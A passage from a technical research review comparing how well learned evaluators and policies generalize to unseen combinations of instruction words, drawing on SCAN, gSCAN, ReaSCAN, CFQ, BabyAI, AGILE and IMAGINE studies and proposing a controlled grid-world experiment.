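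Selection can improve accuracy without a learned evaluator. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* finds that majority voting, which picks the most common answer, improves accuracy on three test sets. A selection experiment therefore needs majority voting as a control. Otherwise, gains from sampling the policy several times may be mistaken for gains from the evaluator. *Variation in Verification* (2025) avoids some of this confusion by reporting verifiers' balanced accuracy on sets of eight answers, half of them correct where possible, separately from the share of correct answers among those the verifier keeps.

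### Retention and its limits

Retention is performance on held-out combinations divided by performance on trained ones. It makes it possible to compare how much two models lose when they start from different levels, but the result depends on the scale. In the invented 20-step example, three reasonable scales give different answers:

| Scale | Policy, trained to held-out | Policy retention | Evaluator, trained to held-out | Evaluator retention |
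|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate or accuracy | 67% to 36% | 54% | 98% to 95% | 97% |
| Corrected for guessing | 67 to 36 | 54% | 96 to 90 | 94% |
| Accuracy per decision | 98% to 95% | 97% | 98% to 95% | 97% |

Without a correction for guessing, an evaluator that falls from 98% accuracy to chance (50%) retains 51% of its accuracy, while a policy that loses all its ability retains almost none. With the correction, both retain about 0%.

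Retention can also hide a large increase in errors. When accuracy per decision falls from 98% to 95%, retention is 97%, but the error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. Retention is also unreliable when success rates are very low. A policy that succeeds on 2% of trained combinations and 1% of held-out ones has a retention of 50%, but a few lucky attempts could change that figure greatly.

Which model appears to generalize better can also depend on whether researchers measure the points lost or the share of performance retained. If an evaluator's corrected score falls from 90 to 70 and a policy's success rate falls from 30% to 15%, the evaluator loses more points (20 against 15) but retains a larger share of its performance (78% against 50%). Researchers therefore have to choose the measure before they see the results.

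### A decisive experiment

A decisive experiment could use a grid world with coloured keys, balls and boxes, where a program can check every outcome. Researchers would withhold several colour-object pairings from training but include each word in other pairings. They would then repeat the experiment with different pairings withheld, in case some are unusually easy.

The policy and the evaluator would be trained on the same demonstrations, the policy to copy the actions and the evaluator to classify the final states. Each final state would be labeled a success for the demonstration's instruction and, where the program confirms it, a failure for a near-miss instruction. The two models would still get different amounts of information, because a 20-step demonstration contains 20 actions but only one outcome. Training both on several amounts of data would show how much this difference matters.

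The evaluator and the policy should also use the same network, apart from the final layer. Ficek and colleagues found that models which write better code generally write better tests too, so comparing a strong evaluator with a weak policy would partly measure the difference between their networks. If both are language models, they also need the same opportunity to reason. In one of Weng and Huang's tests, where guessing would score 25%, three models scored 5% to 9% when they answered immediately and 70% to 100% when they wrote out their reasoning first.

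To compare the two models on the same scale, researchers could place three objects in each room and record which one the policy approaches. The evaluator would score the final position corresponding to each object, and the highest score would count as its choice. Each model would then have a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. Researchers would still report the policy's full success rate and the evaluator's yes-or-no verdicts, because the policy also has to reach the object and the evaluator needs a threshold for the score that counts as success.

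The yes-or-no test would use final states produced by the policy under test, because they contain the errors the evaluator would face in practice. These errors differ between policies, and some are harder to catch. Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes were the easiest to catch for all three verifiers that Pandit and colleagues examined, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's were the hardest when GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro was the verifier. A separate, fixed set of near misses would keep the difficulty equal across policies. It would pair the same final state with "go to the red key" and "go to the blue key", so an evaluator could get both right only by changing its verdict with the instruction. If the policy rarely succeeds on held-out combinations, researchers would have to add correct final states from other sources to measure how often the evaluator accepts successes.

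Researchers would train every model several times from different random starting points, or seeds. The gSCAN policy's results on yellow squares varied widely between training runs, so a difference between single runs of two models could easily be due to luck. Only one thing should change between conditions at a time. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) follows this rule when comparing sources of failed examples for robot reward models, keeping the training setup fixed and changing only the source and number of examples.

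Finally, researchers would retrain copies of the policy on the held-out instructions, some with the learned reward and others with the program's output as the true reward. If both groups fail, the task is too hard for the training method. If only the group with the learned reward fails, the evaluator's errors are the likely cause. Researchers should keep the evaluator's scores from this stage separate from its zero-shot scores, because a policy can learn to exploit an evaluator's mistakes during training.

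*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) is the closest existing match to this design. It scored the policy and reward function of its agent, IMAGINE, separately on held-out instructions, but it tested the reward function on states from a different policy.

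## What do SCAN and gSCAN show about recognizing a goal and carrying it out?

SCAN and gSCAN test policies, and neither includes a learned evaluator. gSCAN is still relevant because a policy can fail an instruction either by going to the wrong object or by reaching the right object with the wrong actions. An evaluator that sees only the outcome must still identify the right object, but it doesn't have to produce the actions. SCAN has no objects to find, so its results are much less informative about evaluators.

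### SCAN since 2017

In SCAN, the policy must translate the command "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into the actions LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. "Opposite left" means two left turns before the action, "thrice" repeats the walk, and "and" puts the two parts in order. The whole language has 13 words and six actions. The policy translates one string of symbols into another without observing a room.

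The original SCAN results, released in 2017, are now mainly of historical interest. Lake and Baroni found that their networks did almost perfectly on randomly withheld commands but failed on longer sequences and on new commands containing "jump", which they had seen only by itself in training. When "turn left" was tested the same way, the best network got 90.3% right, probably because the action LTURN also occurred in the answers to many other training commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP occurred only in the answer to "jump". Even the successful networks made strange errors. One handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

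Accuracy on the remaining composed "jump" commands rose from 38.3% with eight such commands in the training data to 88.4% with 32. *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) found a similar pattern with words the networks already knew well. Networks that had seen many commands of the form "walk around right" could carry out "jump around right", but could not work out "around right" from separate experience with "around" and "right".

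Researchers have since solved SCAN in several ways, usually by giving the system help with the structure of commands. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) reports that systems that infer explicit grammar rules reached perfect accuracy. It also reports that least-to-most prompting, in which a language model breaks a command into simpler parts and translates them one after another, solved the benchmark with only 14 worked examples. *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (2021) trained a network to predict two extra sequences that track the structure of each command, and the network reached perfect accuracy on longer sequences. A program generated the extra sequences from SCAN's grammar, so they gave the network information that ordinary demonstrations leave implicit.

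Without such help, longer sequences remain hard even for pretrained language models. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* first trained two models of seven and eight billion parameters on correct SCAN sequences, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. Each model produced eight attempts per training command, and a program gave a reward of 1 to attempts that exactly matched the correct answer and 0 to all others. On longer sequences, accuracy rose from 11.9% to 18.5% for Llama and from 18.4% to 22.7% for Qwen. The gains on new "turn left" commands were smaller, at 2.5 and 1.1 points.

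The reward in this experiment came from a programmed checker that already had the correct answers to the training commands. The results are therefore evidence about how feedback on whole answers changes a policy, not about how a learned evaluator handles new combinations.

Two papers from November 2026 report mixed results for more recent methods. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) examined networks trained on many small invented languages. For each language, the network sees 14 examples and must then interpret new expressions. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 95.2% on the standard benchmark for this method. But its accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-symbol inputs to 64.5% on eight-symbol inputs, although both lengths occurred in training. It also answered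 each part of a two-rule chain correctly but failed on the whole chain. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the networks recombine structures from training and do not learn abstract rules.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, report better results for systems in which a language model writes a program that divides a task and sends the pieces to fresh copies of the model. After training only on short tasks, the best of these systems generalized to tasks 2 to 64 times as long, while the same model without the program improved less. The program does part of the combining, much as in least-to-most prompting. An evaluator could also divide an instruction and check each part separately, so a fair comparison would have to allow this for both the evaluator and the policy, or for neither.

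### Why a full check in SCAN amounts to a translation

SCAN is a poor test of whether judging generalizes better than doing. Each command has only one correct action sequence, so fully checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. An evaluator could instead translate the actions back into a command and compare the words, but it would reject some correct answers. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), which reversed SCAN so that networks had to recover the command from the actions, pointed out that several commands can share one sequence. For example, "jump twice" and "jump and jump" both produce JUMP JUMP.

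An evaluator can easily reject some wrong sequences, such as one without JUMP for "jump twice", but policies rarely make such obvious mistakes, so most of the wrong sequences it would have to judge are nearly right. In the reinforcement learning experiment, one version of Llama received partial credit for using the right actions and for arranging them in the right pattern. On longer sequences, its answers contained 98% of the required kinds of action and matched 92% of the positions in the required pattern, but only 23% were entirely correct.

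Lake and Baroni came close to testing a policy as its own evaluator. To check whether their networks failed because the search for the most probable answer had missed the correct one, they compared the probabilities a network assigned to its own wrong sequence and to the correct sequence. On the length test, the wrong sequence was more probable in almost every case. An evaluator that used the network's probabilities would therefore have scored the wrong sequence above the correct one for nearly all of these errors.

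Even a perfect evaluator could not have fixed all of these failures by choosing among the models' answers. On the length test, the 2026 reinforcement learning paper drew ten answers per command from each model. The model trained only on correct sequences got 11.0% of commands right with one answer, and at least one of its ten answers was right for 23.8%, which is the most any evaluator could achieve by choosing among them. For the model trained with partial credit, the figures were 23.9% with one answer and 24.4% with ten. Training with partial credit had mostly raised the probability of correct answers that the first model could already produce, and neither model produced a correct answer for about three quarters of the commands.

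A separately trained evaluator might still be better than the policy's own probabilities for judging SCAN sequences. No one appears to have published a test of such an evaluator on SCAN or on COGS, a similar benchmark in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas.

### Learned checkers on two related tests

The closest experiment uses CFQ, a set of about 239,000 English questions paired with database queries. In *Improving Compositional Generalization in Classification Tasks via Structure Annotations*, Kim, Ravikumar and colleagues (2021) turned it into a yes-or-no task in which a network decides whether a question and a query mean the same thing. The training and test questions contained the same words in similar proportions, but the split made their combinations as different as possible. The wrong queries were mistakes made by translation models.

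The measure was AUC, the probability that the checker scores a randomly chosen correct pair above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The networks' AUC was at least 0.993 on familiar combinations and between 0.831 and 0.879 on new ones. After a correction for guessing, roughly 67% to 77% of their performance on familiar combinations carried over to new ones. When Kim and colleagues paired questions with randomly chosen queries instead, performance did not drop on new combinations.

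The CFQ result shows that a network can fail on new combinations even when its task is only to answer yes or no. It doesn't settle whether the checker generalizes better than a policy, because the experiment measured only the checker. The wrong queries in the test also came from models that had trained on similar combinations, so they may differ from the mistakes of a policy that has never seen such combinations. Information about structure helped here, as it did in SCAN. When the network could connect words only along the grammatical structure of the question and the query, or between matching names, its score on new combinations rose to as much as 0.972.

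An experiment with image captions does compare a learned evaluator with a policy, and the evaluator generalized much better to new combinations. In *Compositional Generalization in Image Captioning*, Nikolaus, Abdou and colleagues (2019) withheld 24 pairs of concepts, such as "black cat" and "eat man", from the training captions. A caption generator trained with these pairs used them in at least one of five captions for 33.3% of the relevant images, but for only 6.5% when trained without them, so it retained about 20% of its score. A separate model that ranks captions by how well they fit an image scored 47.0% when trained with the pairs and 46.3% without them, retaining about 99%.

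Several differences between the two tasks weaken this comparison. The generator had to mention the pair unprompted, and it often described the object correctly but omitted the adjective or chose another. That counts as a failure, although "a cat on a sofa" is a true description of a black cat on a sofa. The ranker chose from a list of five correct captions and captions of 1,000 other images. The other captions each contained one of the two concepts, but most described quite different scenes, so a ranker could find the caption about a sofa without combining "black" with "cat". The two models also had different designs.

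The experiment does establish a specific weakness of generators. Nikolaus and colleagues traced the failures mainly to the part of the model that produces language, which assigned low probability to word pairs it had not seen. A ranker doesn't have to produce the words, so this weakness affects it less. They then built a model that generates captions and reranks them, and it handled new pairs substantially better than the earlier generators.

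### gSCAN: the right place, the wrong actions

gSCAN puts commands like SCAN's into a room, so that a policy has to find something as well as do something. The room is usually a six-by-six grid with circles, squares and cylinders in four colours and four sizes. Ruis and colleagues trained their baseline policy on more than 300,000 demonstrations. Besides the tests of colours and adverbs, they withheld all training examples in which the target lay south-west of the agent, although the agent had often walked south and often walked west. The baseline got none of these commands right. It got 35.0% right when "small" had to pick out a size of circle that the training commands had never called small, but 92.5% when it had to push a heavy square that it had only ever pulled.

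A better network removed most of these failures. *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) used a Transformer in which the representations of the command and the room influence each other. It produced the exact action sequence in 99.9% of cases for yellow squares and 99.3% for red squares, both far above the baseline. It also got 99.0% right on the new use of "small". Changing the network raised the score on red squares by about 76 points, which is larger than most gaps anyone would expect between judging and doing.

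Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *ReaSCAN*, argue that gSCAN makes these colour tests too easy. The agent needs both the colour and the shape to identify the target in only 62.7% of the yellow-square tests and 62.5% of the red-square tests. In the others, one word or a size is enough. This objection matters less for Qiu and colleagues' policy than for weaker ones, because even if all of that policy's errors fell on the tests that require both words, it would still have got about 99.8% of those right for yellow squares and 98.8% for red squares. An evaluator could therefore do almost no better than this policy on new pairs of colour and shape.

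The new policy still failed on the unseen direction and on adverbs. To find out why, Qiu and colleagues checked where the agent ended up:

| Held-out test | Entire action sequence correct | Correct final position |
|---|---|---|
| Target to the south-west | 0% | 0% |
| "Cautiously", seen in one training example | 0% | 97.9% |
| "Pull" with "while spinning" | 22.2% | 88.2% |

On the adverb tests, the agent usually reached the right place but didn't move in the required manner. "Cautiously" requires it to look both ways before each step by turning left, right, right and left. "While spinning" requires it to make a full turn on the spot as it moves from cell to cell. Qiu and colleagues illustrate one failure in which the agent found the right object but left out some of the required actions.

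Every final position in the table comes from the policy, and no separate evaluator judged anything. The figures therefore show only that one part of the policy's skill generalized to the new combination while another part did not. They don't show that recognizing a goal generalizes better than carrying out an instruction.

From the gSCAN results, we can work out what an evaluator would have accepted if it saw only the final position and judged it perfectly. On "pull" with "while spinning", it would accept 88 of every 100 attempts, but only 22 of those 88 would have followed the whole instruction. On "cautiously", it would accept 98 of every 100, none of which would have followed the whole instruction. Using this evaluator as a reward would teach the policy to ignore the adverb.

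A trajectory evaluator could catch these failures, but it would also have to combine the verb with the adverb. It could easily reject an agent that never turned, but an agent that left out one of several spins would be harder to catch. gSCAN gives no reason to expect that an evaluator would learn this combination more easily than the policy did.

In the south-west test, by contrast, only the policy faces anything new. Ruis and colleagues found that their agent usually walked all the way west or all the way south and then failed to turn. An evaluator that sees the final state without the starting point can't tell which direction the agent came from, and agents in the training data reached the same cells from other directions. It would probably judge these attempts as well as any others while the policy scored zero. That would help anyone supervising the policy, but it would not show that the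 evaluator had combined "south" and "west", since its task never required it to.

### Giving the policy the target

An agent's final position is an imperfect measure of whether its policy has identified the target. In *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022) argue that this measure mixes finding the target with walking to it, and that an agent that pushes or pulls an object may correctly end up far from where the object started. They separated the two skills more cleanly by training a similar Transformer with the number of the target's cell added to each command, so that it no longer had to find the target.

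On gSCAN, this information barely changed accuracy on the hard tests. Accuracy stayed at zero for the south-west direction and for "cautiously", and rose only from 22.9% to 23.4% for "pull" with "while spinning". The policy's difficulty on these tests was in producing the actions.

On ReaSCAN, the same experiment had the opposite result. Wu and colleagues designed this benchmark to make finding the target harder, with commands such as "walk to the circle that is in the same row as a red square". They also added distractors, such as objects that would be the target if the agent misread one attribute or ignored one clause. Sikarwar and colleagues' policy scored 93.1% on red squares, 86.0% on two relations that had never occurred together, and 76.3% on commands with one more clause than any in training. With the target's cell added to the command, it scored 99.9% on every test.

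ReaSCAN is therefore the more informative benchmark for the case against evaluators. The policy fails there at identifying which circle the command describes, and route planning causes almost none of its errors. An outcome evaluator would not need to plan a route, but it would still have to identify the circle, so it would have almost no advantage over the policy unless it learned to do that better.

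Sikarwar and colleagues also tested how well the target's location can be predicted from the policy's internal representations. They froze the part of the network that processes the command and the room, and trained a single extra layer to predict the target's cell. This recognizer scored 85.7% on red squares, 83.5% on the new pair of relations and 70.2% on the longer commands, slightly below the full policy in each case. Across the tests, it failed on 88.3% of the examples that the policy got wrong.

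The recognizer had to rely on what the policy had already learned, so it is not an independent evaluator. A reward model built from the policy's network starts from the same representations, but developers normally train the whole network further, which could correct some of the errors it shares with the policy.

Shared errors can also come from the training data. The policy scored only 27.3% on a ReaSCAN test that uses commands with two nested clauses, such as "the square that is in the same row as the cylinder that is in the same column as the circle". Sikarwar and colleagues showed that the training commands don't settle whether the second "that is" describes the cylinder or the square. The policy's answers matched the square reading 93% of the time. An evaluator trained on the same commands would have no better grounds for choosing a reading, however simple its task. After the researchers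 added nested commands to the training data, accuracy was 85.6% on commands with even deeper nesting.

Recognition can be very easy to learn when it involves only colours and shapes. Sikarwar and colleagues reduced the task to picking the cell that a phrase such as "red cylinder" describes, and trained a single-layer Transformer on it. The network scored 100% even on red circles, which were absent from its training data. They found that each word of the command adds a large amount to a cell's score if it matches the object there. A red cylinder matches both words, while a blue cylinder or a red circle matches only one, so the red cylinder scores highest. Because the network scores each word separately, it can also handle new pairs of words.

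A success classifier could use the same computation to judge whether an agent has stopped in the right place. But testing whether it learns to do so from examples of success and failure requires training goal classifiers separately from the policy.

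## Do goal classifiers in grid worlds recognize combinations they were not trained on?

Some goal classifiers recognize nearly every combination that was missing from their training data, while others fail almost completely on the same test. The most direct evidence still comes from three studies in simple simulated worlds, published between 2018 and 2022. In these studies, the network's design affected generalization more than whether it served as an evaluator or a policy.

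### How AGILE learns what counts as success

AGILE, the oldest of the three systems, works in a five-by-five grid containing red, blue and green circles, squares and triangles. The agent can walk around, pick up blocks and drop them. A typical instruction is to put a red circle directly above a blue square. Bahdanau and colleagues gave the reward model a fixed collection of instructions, each with a picture of a correct result. Neither the reward model nor the policy gets demonstrations of how to reach these results.

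The reward model learns to distinguish these pictures from stored states of the policy's own attempts, which count as failures. The policy's reward depends only on whether a state is rated above 0.5, so the policy gains nothing by reaching a state rated 0.99 instead of one rated 0.51.

Labelling all of the policy's states as failures becomes a problem once the policy improves. When the policy correctly puts the red circle above the blue square, that state is also stored as a failure, and the reward model learns to reject it. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore rank the stored states by the reward model's score and discard the highest-scoring ones as probable successes. They got the best results by discarding 75%. When they discarded less, the policy learned faster at first but began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps.

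Discarding the highest-scoring states also removes near misses, such as a red circle above a blue triangle, which are the most informative failures for the reward model. Its classifications still eventually matched a programmed checker's 99.5% of the time, although it classified many wrong states as correct early in training. The policy trained on its rewards succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, compared with 99.9% for the best policy trained on the checker's rewards. All these figures are for instructions in the training set.

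### A held-out test with no gap

When Bahdanau and colleagues withheld a random 10% of AGILE's 990 instructions from training, the policy succeeded as often on those as on the instructions it was trained on. They did not report the reward model's accuracy on the withheld instructions, so the test cannot show which model generalized better. Because the policy's success rate did not drop, the reward model could at best have generalized equally well.

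The test was also easy for both models because the grammar of the instructions was built into their networks. Each word had its own small module, and a program connected the modules according to the structure of the instruction. For "a red circle above a blue square", the output of the "circle" module went into the "red" module, the output of "square" went into "blue", and both results went into "above". A new instruction was therefore a new arrangement of modules that had already been trained together in similar arrangements. Bahdanau and colleagues also tried an ordinary network without these modules. Its policy succeeded in 97.5% of episodes, but they reported no held-out test for it.

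Some instructions also had the same meaning as another instruction. For example, "stand east of the square" describes the same goal as "make the square lie to your west". Because only a random 10% of instructions were withheld, the equivalent of a withheld instruction would usually have stayed in training.

A second task tested whether the reward model could handle new states. Its 36 instructions named arrangements of blocks, such as a line or a circle, and about 390 million states satisfy them. The reward model saw 100,000 of these. People judged 200 attempts by the best of ten trained policies and found the right arrangement in 92% of those with four blocks and 24% of those with eight. In the harder episodes, the agent tended towards the correct shape, but blocks of the other colour got in its way. The reward model had evidently learned enough from a tiny fraction of the possible examples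 to train a policy, although it had seen every instruction before.

### Keeping the goal and changing the physics

In their best-known test of the reward model, Bahdanau and colleagues made all red squares immovable after training. To put a red square above a blue circle, for example, the agent now had to move the circle. On instructions that mentioned a red square, the policy's success fell from 98% to 52%. They then froze the reward model and used its rewards to train the policy further in the changed environment, and success rose to 69.3%.

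They concluded that knowledge of "what" to achieve generalizes better to new environments than knowledge of "how", but the experiment shows only that the old reward model was still useful for training after the physics changed. A red square above a blue circle looks the same whether or not the square can move, so the reward model's task was almost the same as before and included no new combinations of words.

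The policy recovered about 17 of the 46 points it had lost. It is unclear why it did not recover the rest. The reward model may have made mistakes, the policy may have needed more training, or some goals may have become impossible to reach. Identifying the cause would require a second policy trained on the true reward.

### Five kinds of new goal

IMAGINE provides a closer comparison, because Colas and colleagues scored its reward function and its policy separately on held-out goals. The agent acts in Playground, a flat world without grid cells, where it can grasp objects and make animals and plants grow. Animals grow when the agent brings them food or water, but plants grow only when it brings them water.

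After each attempt, a simulated caregiver describes what the agent achieved, for example "grasp green cactus". These descriptions become positive examples for the reward function, and any known goals missing from the description become negative ones. The reward function receives the final state and its differences from the starting state, which show whether something has grown. It applies the same small network to each object and gives a reward if any object satisfies the goal. The policy also processes the objects separately, then adds the results to choose a movement.

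The policy and the reward function receive the goal through the same language encoder, which learns only from the reward function's training. If the policy handles a new phrase well, that may be partly because of what the encoder learned about words in that training.

Colas and colleagues withheld 64 of the 256 achievable goals. They described the results as follows, before any practice on the new goals:

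| What is new | Example | Goals | Reward function | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of colour and object | Grasp red tree | 4 | Good | Excellent |
| Verb with a category | Grasp any animal | 4 | Good | Excellent |
| Verb with an object | Grasp any fly | 4 | Good | Excellent |
| The word "flower" | Grasp red flower | 8 | Poor | Fails |
| Verb with objects that behave differently | Grow any plant | 44 | Good | At most 50% |

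Only the first three rows test pure recombination. Both models did well on those but failed on "flower", which is a new word. The unknown word disrupted the encoding of the whole phrase, although an agent told to grasp a red flower could in principle have looked for something red.

The reward function's and policy's results are hard to compare because they use different measures. Colas and colleagues measured the reward function with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the function accepts most successes and few failures. When they trained it on stored attempts, separately from the policy, its F1 was 0.98 on trained goals and 0.64 on held-out ones, with wide variation between runs. The policy's success rate was 95% on trained goals and 51% on held-out ones. On held-out goals, the reward function therefore kept 65% of its F1 and the policy kept 54% of its success rate.

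Most of the policy's loss probably has nothing to do with combining words. Growing plants accounts for 44 of the 64 held-out goals, and Colas and colleagues say a policy can succeed on at most 50% of these without practice, because it cannot learn that food doesn't make plants grow. A policy that always succeeded on the 12 pure recombinations, succeeded half the time on plants and never succeeded on flowers would average 53%, very close to the actual 51%.

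In a companion paper, *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL*, Karch, Colas and colleagues (2020) tested a version of the reward function that examines objects in pairs. Its F1 was 0.98 on trained goals and 0.94 on 11 of the 12 pure recombinations. But when the original reward function was trained alongside the policy, they found that it seemed to generalize worse than the policy, especially to new pairs of colour and object and to grasping flies, which are among the purest tests of recombination in the study.

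Both papers warn that the scores from joint training may not reflect how well the reward function judged the policy it was training, because the test states came from a different policy's attempts. With that caveat, IMAGINE offers no evidence that the evaluator combined familiar words better than the policy did.

### Growing plants and practising imagined goals

The evaluator did have an advantage on plants. To recognize that a plant has grown, it needs to identify the plant and detect that it is larger. It could learn about growth from animals and about plants from goals that involve grasping them. The policy could combine the same knowledge and still fail, because it had learned from animals that food and water work equally well. Before practice, it brought plants food or water with equal probability.

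The reward function's advantage came from the task, since the policy had to discover a fact about the world that the reward function did not need. This closely matches the argument that "what" generalizes better than "how". It also suggests that we should expect a similar advantage when success looks familiar but the means of achieving it have changed.

IMAGINE's agent could use this advantage to teach itself new goals, which it practised with rewards from its own reward function. It invented these goals by swapping words that had appeared in otherwise identical phrases. After receiving "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", for instance, it treated "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable and turned "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". This method could produce 56 of the 64 held-out goals, all except those containing "flower", along with impossible ones such as "grow red lamp".

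Practice raised the average success rate on held-out goals from 51% to 76%. The reward function rewarded the agent only when it brought water, and the policy gradually learned to bring it more often. If the policy still failed on every flower goal and succeeded on every pure recombination, its success rate on plants must have been about 83%.

Colas and colleagues also tried random strings of words as additional goals, which brought no significant improvement. When they removed half of the imagined goals, the policy did about as well on the plant goals it had not imagined as on those it had, and better on both than a policy that never imagined any goals. Practicing some new combinations therefore helped the policy with similar ones.

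The 25-point gain comes from re-optimization, so it measures how useful the reward function was as a teacher, not how much better it generalized.

### Five networks on the same test

The clearest measurements of goal recognition come from the BabyAI grid world, which has 19 levels, from going to a single object to following long instructions with several parts. A built-in program called the BabyAI bot can solve every level and supplies the demonstrations. BabyAI is still in use, and *Minari* (2026), a collection of reinforcement learning datasets, includes 170 BabyAI datasets covering all the levels.

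Spilsbury and Ilin used a level in which the agent must go to a ball, box or key in one of six colours. They withheld one object for each colour: the red ball, green box, blue key, purple ball, grey box and yellow key. The agent also had to signal when it had finished. Signalling in front of the wrong object ended the attempt, so the agent couldn't succeed by visiting every object in turn.

Spilsbury and Ilin's classifier decides whether a final state satisfies an instruction. One part finds the cell that the agent is facing, and the other scores how well each cell matches the instruction. The classifier gives the state a high score if the agent is facing a high-scoring cell. They trained it to match final states from demonstrations with the right instructions and to reject final states from other instructions, without labels for which cell contained the goal.

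They then tried five networks for the part that scores the cells, and measured how accurately each one located the goal with a version of F1:

| Network | Trained pairs | Held-out pairs | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 0.983 | 0.015 | 2% |
| Sparse attention | 0.974 | 0.069 | 7% |
| Transformer | 1.000 | 0.799 | 80% |
| Factored attention | 0.891 | 0.739 | 83% |
| Sparse factored attention | 0.951 | 0.951 | 100% |

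FiLM, in which the instruction adjusts how strongly the network responds to different visual features, was almost perfect on trained pairs but nearly useless on held-out ones. Testing it only on familiar instructions would not have revealed this failure. The Transformer did much better on held-out pairs, but its results on them varied widely with its random starting point.

The sparse factored network works by judging colour and object type separately. Leaving out a third attribute that plays no part in this task, the score of a cell is

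S = σ(α·m_colour + β) × σ(α·m_type + β)

where m_colour measures how well the words of the instruction match the cell's colour, m_type measures how well they match its object type, α and β are learned numbers, and σ again converts each result to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a match gives 0.95 and a mismatch gives 0.05. For the instruction "red ball", a red ball scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. A red key scores 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, and so does a blue ball. The network can learn "red" from red keys and boxes and "ball" from balls of other colours, so it needs no example of a red ball.

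Multiplying separate scores isn't quite enough, because the network can still learn false links between words and attributes. Without a penalty on these links, it linked the word "box" partly to blue. Spilsbury and Ilin penalized every link between a word and an attribute, which leaves only the links the network needs. This sparsity penalty raised the score on held-out pairs from 0.739 to 0.951. It did almost nothing for plain sparse attention, which treated colour and type as a single unit.

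The solution depends on BabyAI supplying the colour and type of each object as separate numbers, and on Spilsbury and Ilin making the whole grid visible. A network working from camera images would first have to learn to separate colour from shape. Their method also handles only single goals, so it could not evaluate "go to the red ball and then the blue key".

### The policies in the same experiment

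Spilsbury and Ilin also trained policies to imitate the demonstrations. Two of them, one based on FiLM and the other on a Transformer, were standard designs that mapped the instruction and the grid directly to an action. Both did worse on held-out pairs than on trained ones, although the Transformer policy did fairly well with many demonstrations. The Transformer was the better of the two designs, as it was for classifiers.

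A third policy used the sparse factored network to find the goal. The researchers trained that network first, froze it and added a planning network, which learned to reach whichever cell had a high score. With 50 demonstrations per goal, this policy performed about as well as the standard policies did at their best, which they typically needed 2,500 demonstrations per goal to reach. It did equally well on trained and held-out pairs.

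Once the goal-finding network has marked a cell, the planner's task is the same whether the cell holds a red ball or a blue one. The policy therefore generalizes to new combinations as well as its goal-finding network does. A classifier that recognizes new combinations can also be used as that network, at least when the route does not depend on the wording of the instruction. This removes much of the evaluator's supposed advantage over the policy.

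### Is it the role or the network?

In Spilsbury and Ilin's experiment, changing the network but not the goal-recognition task raised retention from 2% to 100%. None of the three studies found a nearly as large difference between judging and acting.

In IMAGINE, architecture affected both the reward function and the policy. Colas and colleagues compared their networks, which process each object separately, with "flat" networks that process the whole scene at once. The flat reward function had an F1 of 0.60 on trained goals and 0.22 on held-out ones, compared with 0.98 and 0.64 for the object-by-object version. The flat policy succeeded on 40% of trained goals and, without imagined goals, on 17% of held-out ones, compared with 95% and 51%. Practising imagined goals did not help the flat policy, even though its rewards came from the object-by-object reward function, which suggests that a good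 evaluator is of limited use if the policy's network can't apply what it learns from the rewards.

*Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) compared a classifier with an agent whose network differed only in its final layers, and the agent generalized better. Both received instructions such as "find a red ball" in a simulated three-dimensional room with two objects. Training excluded some pairs of colour and shape. The classifier chose the left or right object from a still image of the room, while the agent had to move around the room and bump into the correct object.

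The classifier's accuracy fell from 95% on trained pairs to 80% on held-out ones, while the agent scored 100% on both. Guessing would have given each of them about 50%, so the classifier retained two thirds of its above-chance accuracy and the agent retained all of it. Hill and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent viewing each object from many distances and angles as it moved, which gave it more varied examples of the same colours and shapes.

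This result counts against the idea that recognizing a target always generalizes better than reaching it. It does not clearly refute the strong claim about evaluators, because the classifier selected a target and never judged whether an attempt had succeeded. A success classifier would receive an image from the agent's final position, often with the object close up. But it could have a similar disadvantage if it learned only from final images while the policy learned from the whole trajectory.

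Other experiments in the same paper suggest that the training data and the viewpoint also matter. Agents that learned instructions such as "find something that is not a box" with six objects followed such instructions correctly for only 40% of other objects, which is worse than guessing. Agents trained with 100 objects reached 78%. In a grid world, agents learned to put a few objects on a bed and then had to do the same with other objects. They succeeded 40% of the time when they saw the whole grid from a fixed viewpoint and 60% when the view moved with them.

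In all three main studies, the classifiers had a fixed view of the whole scene, and Spilsbury and Ilin's world had only three types of object. The weaker classifiers might have done better with a moving view or more varied objects. A policy might also have benefited, so these conditions do not clearly favour classifiers or policies.

### Newer evaluators face different tests

Researchers have since built more capable evaluators, but they have mostly tested them on kinds of novelty other than new combinations. One reason is that BabyAI has no ready-made test of new combinations. Researchers usually separate training from testing by the random seed that generates each episode, so the same instruction can appear in both (*Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). That paper reserved episodes whose instructions contained certain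 phrases, but used them to test policies rather than evaluators.

Work on robots has the same limitation. *ActProbe* (2026) trained a detector to predict from a robot policy's actions whether an attempt will fail. Its average AUC on unfamiliar tasks was 0.86, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A detector trained on one policy and applied to another had an AUC between 0.58 and 0.70, depending on the type of task. The unfamiliar tasks did not isolate new combinations of familiar words.

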